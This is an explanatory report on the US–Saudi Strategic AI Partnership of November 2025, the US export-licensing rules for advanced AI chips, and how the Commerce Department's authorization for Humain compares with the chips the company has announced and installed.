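# The US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership and chip sales to Humain

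## What the two governments signed and what US export law requires

The Strategic AI Partnership is a memorandum on artificial intelligence between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Prince Faisal bin Farhan, the Saudi foreign minister, signed it in Washington in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to President Trump. It covers the supply of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, the building of data centers there, and investment between the two countries. On 19 November, within a day or so of the signing, the US Commerce Department authorized Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The two acts differ greatly in legal weight, because the memorandum records what the governments intend, while chips can be shipped to Saudi Arabia only if US export rules allow it.

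The crown prince launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh, and chairs the company. Its owner is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, which invests state money to build industries that do not depend on oil. Humain is the fund's AI company and is meant to run data centers and cloud services, develop Arabic-language models and sell AI applications. The fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, attended the November summit on the Saudi side, according to the official closing statement in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Joint Statement Following the Saudi-US Summit* (2025). The Saudi state is therefore a party to the memorandum and also, through the fund, owns the company buying the chips.

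### Why the chips need a licence

Washington controls advanced AI chips because of what a buyer can do with many of them in one place. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), US officials cited the use of advanced models to design weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Their main concern is China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) traces the policy to October 2022 and describes its purpose as limiting the computing power that Chinese-headquartered companies can obtain. Saudi Arabia is relevant mainly because China might obtain chips, or the use of them, through it.

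The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 empowers the president to regulate technology exports and directs him to do so primarily through the Commerce Department, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. An export licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer, and it may carry conditions. Historically, the controls have applied to the hardware itself. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. Until November 2026, therefore, US controls did not bar a foreign data center from renting out its chips to a customer who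 could not have received the chips themselves.

The controls of October 2022 were aimed at China. Saudi Arabia's licence requirement comes from a second rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued a year later to widen those controls. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described it as an effort to close loopholes in the first. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023. It required exporters to get a licence to send the most capable chips to a much longer list of countries, and to any company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

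BIS defined the longer list using its Country Groups, which determine how strictly the United States controls exports to each country. Group D covers countries of concern and has five parts: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. The 2023 chip requirement applied to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, apart from a few close partners. China is in D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places Saudi Arabia in only two parts of Group D, D:3 and D:4, as did the 2011 version.

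Saudi Arabia falls under the chip controls because of its missile listing, which predates those controls by more than a decade and had nothing to do with AI. Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman have the same two listings.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its long end

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single worldwide system. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into tiers. A few allies could buy nearly without limit, arms-embargoed countries could buy hardly any, and most of the world, including Saudi Arabia, fell in between. BIS limited each country in this middle tier to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules, through 2027. That was roughly 50,000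 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading product of 2023. Companies that submitted to stricter security vetting could obtain more, outside the national ceiling. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers willing to accept safeguards.

The ceiling never applied to anyone. Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it meant to rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, instructed his staff not to enforce it (Reed Smith, 2025). Trump was in Riyadh that day. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that whatever came next might give the United States leverage in bilateral negotiations. That fairly describes the setting of the Saudi memorandum, since without a fixed national allotment,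 the number of chips a Gulf state could buy was open to negotiation.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal the rule for another eighteen months. It sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO examined the May 2025 announcement and found that the order not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not submitted it, and the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in its interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to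 Morrison Foerster, it kept some parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips that rely on US technology.

For most of the period in which Humain was seeking chips, it was unclear whether a sale to a Saudi buyer needed a licence. The Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 list of countries with a worldwide requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce. BIS answered part of the question in June 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) report its guidance that companies with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau still needed a licence, because that requirement dated from 2023 and the Diffusion Rule had only moved it to another section. Crowell & Moring (2026) add that the non-enforcement policy covered "destination-based controls" in transactions without such companies. Saudi Arabia's requirement is destination-based,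 so on a literal reading a purely Saudi purchase might have gone ahead without a licence.

The Commerce Department acted as if the sale to Humain still needed permission. In November 2025 it announced an authorization for the company, with security and reporting conditions attached. Morrison Foerster says there was "a lack of clarity" in the interim about which elements of the Diffusion Rule remained valid. The November 2026 rule settles the question for future sales by restoring the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia.

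### Riyadh in May 2025

Trump and the crown prince signed the Strategic Economic Partnership, a broad framework for trade and investment, in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. Ministries and agencies of the two countries added documents on energy, mining, defence, justice and space, among other subjects. AI featured in the visit through company deals, several of them Humain's, and Saudi investment pledges. Some accounts also date the AI memorandum to this visit, but the White House treated it as a November agreement. Its *Fact Sheet* (2025) named the memorandum among the agreements that Trump and the crown prince had just finalized, and credited the May visit with $600 billion in investment commitments.

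The mistake is understandable and probably comes largely from confusion with the United Arab Emirates. Trump went on to Abu Dhabi later that week, where the US and UAE governments did unveil an AI accord, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, called it a landmark agreement and named a large data center in Abu Dhabi as its first project. Writers who cover the Gulf as a whole tend to group the two countries together. Robert Mogielnicki's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, refers to "major bilateral AI agreements" from the May tour, but the only government AI accord it names from the tour is the Emirati one.

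### One document or two

Sources differ on what the two governments signed in November and when. The White House fact sheet announced an "AI Memorandum of Understanding", while the State Department announced a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership". Mogielnicki treats these as two events, a memorandum on 18 November and a partnership the following day. Zawya reports that Rubio and Prince Faisal signed on Tuesday the 18th, but Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) dates the signing to Wednesday the 19th.

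The strategic partnership and the memorandum are probably the same document. In their closing statement on the visit, the governments listed what they had signed, down to an arrangement on vehicle safety standards and a memorandum on education, and the only AI item they named was the strategic partnership. If they had signed a second AI agreement, it would be hard to explain why both left it out. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia secures access to cutting-edge American AI systems under strategic agreement* (2025) also applied the White House's description of the memorandum to the partnership. If the signing took place on the 18th, as Zawya reported, there appear to be two successive events only because the State Department published its note a day later. This evidence is not conclusive, since neither government has said in these statements that the two names refer to the same document.

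### What the public descriptions contain

Neither the fact sheet nor the State Department's note reproduces the memorandum's articles, so outsiders have to rely on summaries. The fullest summary is the State Department's note, the *Joint Statement* (2025) by Rubio and Prince Faisal. Its central passage, which MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) also quotes, lists the partnership's scope as advanced semiconductors, AI applications, AI infrastructure, "building national capabilities" and high-value investment. The ministers said the partnership would draw on Saudi land, energy and location, and on the American technology industry, to build clusters of data centers. They expected uses in health, education, energy, mining and transportation.

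According to the statement, the clusters are to serve "local, regional, and global demand" for AI and cloud computing. The two governments thus envisaged a Saudi industry that sells computing power abroad. A licence that covers only the hardware gives little indication of who the foreign customers will be.

The two sides also emphasize different parts of the agreement. Saudi Gazette lists three pillars: more advanced chips in the kingdom, faster construction of very large data centers, and joint research with a transfer of knowledge from American to Saudi institutions. The White House wrote that the memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". These aims are in tension, though they can be reconciled, and the published summaries do not show how the governments did so. The White House did not specify whose influence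 it meant or what the protection consists of. In the same fact sheet, it tied nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia to "strong nonproliferation standards", an established body of practice, but it named no standard for AI.

The joint statement refers only in general terms to "shared security commitments". It does not specify a number of chips, a timetable or a sum of money. Nor does it mention diversion, which occurs when exported chips are passed to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow.

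### What a memorandum can and cannot do

Judging by the summaries, the document is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Governments usually choose a memorandum of understanding when they want to record intentions without creating legal duties, although a document's legal status depends on its wording, not its title. The summaries describe what the ministers "affirmed" and "highlighted". In the joint statement, neither side commits to deliver anything by a set date, and there is no procedure for resolving disputes. Showing that the document obliges the United States to supply chips would require an article that says so.

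Even a binding agreement between the two governments would not by itself remove an exporter's need for a licence under the 2018 act and the BIS regulations made under it. But the memorandum signed by the two foreign ministers can influence the officials who decide on licences. Mogielnicki reports that the deals of May 2025 had moved slowly, partly because of resistance within the US bureaucracy, and the secretary of state's signature shows licensing officials what their superiors want. He also asks whether the two governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of chip exports, or whether Washington was releasing a small quantity to keep its leverage. The public summaries are consistent with either possibility.

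The other way to allow chip exports is to change the rules, as the United States did for the UAE. For years the UAE, like Saudi Arabia, was in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, and its May 2025 AI accord with Washington did not change that. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a final rule that moved the UAE from those groups to A:5, which includes most close US allies and opens more exceptions to the licence requirement. One of those exceptions is open only to Emirati entities that the bureau has approved. Saudi Arabia was still in D:3 and D:4 in August 2026, so Humain's purchases continue to depend on licences.

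## How chip exports to Humain are licensed and on what conditions

Saudi Arabia is still subject to the licence requirement, so Humain's large chip purchases need the Commerce Department's approval. The department's licensing rules are public, but the 2018 export control act generally keeps information about individual licences confidential, so outsiders know the terms of Humain's approval only in outline.

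### From application to inspection

The seller normally applies for the licence. For Nvidia hardware, the applicant may be Nvidia or a company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. The applicant files through BIS's online system and states the items, quantity, recipient and intended use. Humain supplies information about itself and its data centers. The seller can delay a sale by not applying, and BIS can return an incomplete application.

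Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to refer the application to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each has thirty days to recommend approval, denial or approval with conditions, and a department that does not answer counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The order allows ninety days for the whole process, excluding time when the applicant is answering questions or officials are making checks abroad. State, Defense and Energy cannot veto a sale on their own, but any of them can delay it.

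The Gulf sales moved slowly. Six months passed between Trump's visit and the first authorization for Humain, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Even after that authorization, a January 2026 Middle East Institute memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), urged Washington to lay out a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf.

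A BIS licence sets the quantity, the buyer and the conditions, and the exporter has to tell the buyer which conditions the buyer must meet. When the exporter ships from the United States, it declares the licence to customs officers, who can detain cargo that does not match the licence. Humain's first Nvidia chips cleared these steps within weeks. According to Arabian Business, the company's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced their arrival near the end of 2025 and wanted them running before the new year.

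After delivery, the companies file the reports the licence requires, and BIS can send officers to check that the chips are where they should be. BIS can also amend, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Revocation is most effective before the chips have left the seller. Once they are in a Saudi data center, the US government has to rely on penalties and on Humain's wish for further licences. This is a practical reason to approve a limited quantity at a time.

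### What the Commerce Department authorized

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized chip exports to Humain and to G42, an AI company based in the UAE, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", or the equivalent of up to 70,000 between them. The authorization does not oblige Nvidia to deliver that many or Humain to order them. The department did not name the exporters, so the authorization may consist of one licence for Humain or several.

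The word "equivalent" makes the ceiling a limit on total computing power. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the allowance as chips with computing power equal to that of 35,000 GB300 processors. On that reading, Humain could buy more than 35,000 chips if they were weaker than the GB300, or fewer if they were stronger. The department did not specify how it would compare different models. Total processing performance is the obvious measure, since the chip controls already use it.

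The department's statement also leaves room for chips from Nvidia's competitors, since it refers to "advanced American semiconductors" and uses the GB300 only as a unit. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its MI355X processors were live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". These processors are well above the performance level at which the US controls begin, but AMD did not mention a licence. They may count against the allowance of 35,000, or AMD may equally have obtained a separate licence. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the allowance Humain has left until someone publishes the licence or the count.

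It is also unclear whether Humain has received a later approval. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026), which reviews the Gulf's position a year after the authorization, mentions only the November 2025 approval, although it also reports new deployment plans that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026. BIS does not routinely publish licences, so it could have granted a further approval without a public announcement.

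### Published, reported and unknown conditions

The Commerce Department described the conditions in one sentence, requiring both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that BIS and the companies were still working out details when the department announced the approval. If so, they settled enough for a first shipment to reach Humain within about six weeks.

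Press and academic accounts add a few details, mostly about the UAE. Just Security reports that the US government had used export licences to limit Chinese customers' remote access to data centers there. Humain's licence could plausibly contain a similar limit, because Humain was approved on the same day as the Emirati company G42 and under the same published wording. This is an inference from the UAE case, as the Just Security account does not describe Humain's terms.

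The safeguards are harder to judge because the department has not disclosed which customers Humain may serve, how often it must report, whether inspectors may enter its data centers unannounced, or what happens if it misses a requirement. It also has not said whether Humain can receive the full quantity at once or must first show that it has handled earlier shipments properly.

A 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, shows what the bureau has publicly asked for. It added a data center category to the Validated End User program, under which BIS vets a foreign buyer in advance so that exporters can ship to it without a new licence each time. BIS said it wanted to support AI development abroad while minimizing the risk to national security. The new category took effect on 2 October 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily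 (2024), operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe.

BIS has also published conditions in the Federal Register for licensed sales of some advanced chips to China. Recipients must screen their customers rigorously and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. These two examples show that BIS has used customer checks, security plans, government assurances and limits on remote access elsewhere, but they do not establish that it used any of them for Humain. The available accounts also do not place Humain in the Validated End User program.

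### Did Saudi investment buy the licence?

Some accounts of the Gulf deals suggest that Washington made chip exports conditional on investment in the United States. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion during Trump's visit in May 2025 and raised the figure to $1 trillion during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November. The authorization came that same week, according to Hancock only hours after a US–Saudi investment forum at which Trump hosted the crown prince.

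Just Security cites reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to deliver its promised investments before approving any chip sales. None of these accounts mentions similar pressure on Saudi Arabia over Humain's licence. The department's November 2025 statement linked the approvals to US AI partnerships with both countries and to Trump's AI Action Plan, but did not mention Saudi Arabia's trillion-dollar investment pledge.

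The pledge would also be hard to use as a licence condition. Newsio puts the assets of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign fund, at nearly $1 trillion, which is about as much as the kingdom promised to spend in the United States. Afshin Molavi, a Gulf specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told CNBC that both sides had "skin in the game" even if the total fell short. BIS could hardly suspend a chip licence because such a sum was late. The pledges probably made the sale politically easier to approve, but that does not mean they were a condition of it.

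### The UAE's exemption in July 2026

Humain and G42 were in much the same legal position for eight months after the joint authorization. That changed in July 2026, when the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, moved to a favored Country Group. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE government and approved companies can now obtain advanced computing items without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI.

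The Commerce Department justified easing controls on the UAE largely by citing the country's record as a partner. It pointed to decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the US–Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and Emirati direct investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion.

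For G42, the change removed the ceiling of 35,000 and, according to Just Security, the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Just Security criticizes Washington for giving up oversight when the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. It also doubts that a rule favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last, and expects both countries to seek the same treatment.

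Humain is at a commercial disadvantage because an approved Emirati competitor can order chips without waiting for four departments to review the sale. The Saudi arrangement leaves Washington with more control, since it can still refuse Humain's next application, attach new conditions to it or limit the number of chips. If Saudi Arabia obtained the same status as the UAE, Washington would lose most of that control, and the conditions in Humain's licence might matter only for chips it had already received.

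### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, licence conditions were the US government's main way to restrict whom a Saudi data center served remotely, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that BIS's June 2026 guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

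The rule in force since 19 November 2026 goes further. BIS published it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Its central provision, § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence when three things are true:

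- Someone exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or the servers that contain them, anywhere in the world.
- That party knows that a data center will use them to provide computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China.
- The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. It will review applications case by case, so a Saudi data center could in principle get permission to serve a Chinese company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show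 their users.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together when applying the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If Humain linked two Saudi sites, the power it provided to Chinese-headquartered customers at both would count toward a single total. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping such customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

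The licence requirement also applies to later changes of use. If Humain imported chips for Saudi customers and a year later wanted to rent a large block of them to a Chinese-headquartered company, it would need a licence first, even if the original export was proper. A company that took over the data center would have the same obligation, because it attaches to the chips.

Operators that already provided services above the threshold before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier services contestable. There is no public evidence that Humain has customers for such services, though AMD's announcement shows that it already rents out computing power outside Saudi Arabia.

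The rule applies in the UAE too, because it depends on who uses the chips and makes no exception for favored countries. It restores part of the control over Chinese remote access that Washington gave up there in July. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a downgraded export status. The threshold may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

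### How many chips reach the threshold

A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation (its precision). A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If a chip works at several precisions, its total processing performance is the highest value calculated across them.

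Nvidia advertises about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second for one Blackwell Ultra processor. It also quotes a higher speed for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but the US definition excludes that shortcut. The rating is therefore:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

At eight bits the processor performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second, which gives only 40,000, so the four-bit result applies. Dividing the threshold by the rating gives the number of processors:

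12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

A data center could thus provide the full power of up to 200 processors to Chinese-headquartered customers without a licence under this provision. Nvidia sells these processors in racks of 72, so a third full rack would exceed the limit.

There is a complication in the name. Nvidia uses "GB300" for a module that joins one general-purpose processor to two Blackwell Ultra processors, but people also use it loosely for a single Blackwell Ultra. The Commerce Department wrote "chips" and did not explain which it meant. The choice doubles or halves the results:

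| | GB300 as one processor | GB300 as a two-processor module |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one GB300 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| GB300s that reach 12,000,000 TPP | 200 | 100 |
| Share of Humain's 35,000 | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| TPP of the whole authorization | 2.1 billion | 4.2 billion |

The 35,000 figure more likely counts single processors. Bloomberg refers to 35,000 "processors", and Just Security estimates that the authorization would fill a 100-megawatt data center. Hancock reports that Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia pairs about 27,000 processors with up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 processors would need about 109 megawatts, close to Just Security's estimate, while 70,000 would need more than 200. The comparison is rough because the newer plan may involve a different generation of chips.

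Even on that lower reading, Humain's authorization is about 2.7 times the 790 million TPP that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Saudi Arabia through 2027, not counting exports through the rule's separate channel for vetted companies. Part of the difference arises because new chips support four-bit arithmetic, which raises their TPP rating, and the older H100 does not. By the same measure, Humain could rent slightly more than 0.5% of its authorized computing power to companies headquartered in China before § 744.24 required a licence, unless Humain's own licence sets a stricter limit.

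## How many chips Humain has announced, been allowed and installed

Humain has announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, while the US government has publicly authorized the equivalent of 35,000. Neither Humain nor its suppliers have published a count of the chips now running. News stories tend to run such numbers together: the AFP report in SpaceDaily's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales* (2025) gives the 600,000 and the 35,000 a few paragraphs apart. The figures are easier to read when sorted into four kinds:

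- **Announced:** a company has stated a plan, usually with "up to" in front of the number.
- **Contracted:** a buyer and a seller have signed a binding agreement.
- **Licensed:** the US government has permitted the export.
- **Running:** the chips are installed and doing work for users.

Companies often give the size of a project in megawatts of electric power, which converts only roughly into chips.

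### The announcements

Humain's first large chip announcements date from Trump's visit in May 2025. Nvidia announced that Humain would build data centers with up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years. They would hold several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD, Nvidia's main rival, struck a $10 billion deal to deploy another 500 megawatts within five years. The US government had not yet authorized any of these chips.

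On 19 November 2025, the day of the authorization, Humain announced that it planned to deploy 600,000 chips over three years across Saudi Arabia and the United States (HUMAIN, 2025). It did not say how many would go to each country. Chips installed at its planned American sites would not need an export licence.

In the same release, Humain announced a data center of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Humain would also launch the cluster of 18,000 GB300s with xAI, but those chips were already in the May announcement and do not add to the total. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh. Humain did not say whether these GPUs were part of the 600,000.

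Humain also formed a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco. The venture was to start with 100 megawatts of AMD's MI450 chips in 2026 and grow to as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Fierce Network's *AMD, Cisco, HUMAIN team to deploy 1GW of AI infrastructure*. Because it built on the May deal with AMD, adding its gigawatt to the earlier 500 megawatts would probably count some capacity twice. The largest figure of the week was for a 2-gigawatt project with Luma AI, a video-generation startup, listed in Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington*.

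Humain's next plan with Nvidia, in October 2026, was much smaller and more specific. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the total as about 27,000 GPUs. Deployment of about 6,000 B300s, from the same Blackwell Ultra generation as the GB300, would start in the last quarter of 2026 and take up the first 14 megawatts. About 21,000 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation would follow in mid-2027 and take up another 70 megawatts, of which Humain intends 50 for an unnamed US customer and 20 for its own cloud service. The Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements, and Humain did not say whether the plan counts toward its earlier targets.

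### What has arrived and what is running

The only source for the first Nvidia delivery, in December 2025, is a LinkedIn post by Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) gives neither a quantity nor a model, though the chips were presumably Blackwells. Amin aimed to have them running before the new year, which suggests a modest shipment, since a cluster of 18,000 would normally take far longer than a few days to install. Ismail's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs* (2025) reports that Humain already had chips from Groq, an American company that designs chips for running trained AI models.

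The evidence for AMD's chips is better, because both AMD and Humain said in August 2026 that the MI355X systems were live and already serving customers. Middle East AI News reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called the installation AMD's largest cluster outside the United States for inference, which means running trained models. Amin told the outlet that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, so fewer may have been live in August.

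These chips are an older model than the MI450s that the joint venture had planned for 2026. According to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), the newer generation is now due to come online in the second half of 2027, with up to 250 megawatts. The first large phase is now larger than planned but about a year late. No public report yet shows the B300s from the October 2026 plan in operation.

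The table sets out the main figures.

| Date | Supplier or partner | Quantity | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia | 18,000 GB300s first; several hundred thousand GPUs over five years | Announced | NVIDIA |
| May 2025 | AMD | 500 MW within five years, $10 billion | Announced | Fortune |
| Nov 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Announced | HUMAIN |
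| Nov 2025 | xAI | More than 500 MW | Announced | HUMAIN |
| Nov 2025 | AWS | Up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs | Announced | HUMAIN |
| Nov 2025 | AMD and Cisco | 100 MW in 2026, up to 1 GW by 2030 | Announced | Fierce Network |
| Nov 2025 | American suppliers | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed | SpaceDaily |
| Dec 2025 | Nvidia | First shipment, size undisclosed | Delivered; operation unconfirmed | Saudi Gazette |
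| Aug 2026 | AMD | MI355X systems, part of 13,000 GPUs planned for 2026 | Running | Middle East AI News |
| Oct 2026 | Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 GPUs | Announced | EconoTimes |

None of these rows shows a confirmed contract for a stated number of chips, though Humain and its suppliers may well have signed such contracts without publishing them. The public contracts mostly concern buildings, loans and customers.

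### Six percent of the plan

The authorization covers about 6% of the chips in the November 2025 plan:

35,000 ÷ 600,000 = 5.8%

This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since some of the 600,000 chips are meant for the United States. But Humain would have to put 94% of them there for the authorized 35,000 to cover the rest. The AWS project in Riyadh alone could involve more than four times the authorized number, although AWS might obtain its own licences.

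Electricity is the other constraint. At Just Security's rate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, an estimate made mainly for the UAE, the 600,000 would need about 1.7 gigawatts:

600,000 ÷ 35,000 × 100 MW ≈ 1,700 MW

Humain's figures from October 2026 give a similar result. They work out at 2.3 kilowatts for each B300 and 3.3 for each Vera Rubin chip, so 600,000 chips would need between 1.4 and 2 gigawatts. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) describes a Japanese project that allows 140 megawatts for 27,500 Rubin chips, or 5.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 600,000 chips would need about 3 gigawatts. The gap may arise because some developers count only the computers while others include cooling and the rest of the building.

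Saudi Arabia's data centers had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Humain was then aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of its own by 2030. By November, its target for 2030 was 3 gigawatts (*Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, Arab News, 2026). The three-year period for the 600,000 chips ends in late 2028. Humain will probably miss that date unless most of the chips go to the United States.

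### Does the October 2026 plan fit the authorization?

The 27,000 chips planned are fewer than the 35,000 authorized. But the authorization appears to limit computing power, and one Vera Rubin chip provides more of it than one GB300. The 6,000 B300s would use roughly 6,000 of the allowance, leaving 29,000 for the 21,000 Rubins, so the plan fits only if each Rubin counts as no more than about 1.4 GB300s.

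Nvidia's published figures put it well above that. The company advertises about 35,000 trillion four-bit operations per second for a Rubin processor in training, and 50,000 in inference, against 15,000 for Blackwell Ultra. On the lower figure, a Rubin counts as 2.3 GB300s:

6,000 + (21,000 × 2.3) ≈ 55,000 GB300 equivalents

The plan would then exceed the authorization by more than 50%, even if Humain had received no chips before. It could fit if the authorization refers to two-processor modules, but that reading is less likely.

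A separate licence might also cover the chips for the unnamed American customer, whose 50 megawatts would hold about 15,000 Rubins. Humain's own share would then be about 20,000 GB300 equivalents, which would fit within its allowance if it has used less than 15,000 of that so far. Installing the full 18,000-chip cluster announced in May 2025 would use more than that, and the AMD chips may also count towards the allowance.

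Humain thus probably needs another approval before mid-2027 to carry out the whole plan, unless it or its customer already has one that is not public. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that some Gulf governments worry such approvals will slow after Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its existing Gulf contracts but announce fewer new ones.

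### The customers

Most of the customers named so far are foreign technology companies. Luma AI has made the firmest commitment on record. It contracted to buy all of the first 100 megawatts from the AMD and Cisco venture, according to a news summary in AllMind AI's *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*. That phase was planned for 2026, so Luma has presumably had to wait or use the older chips.

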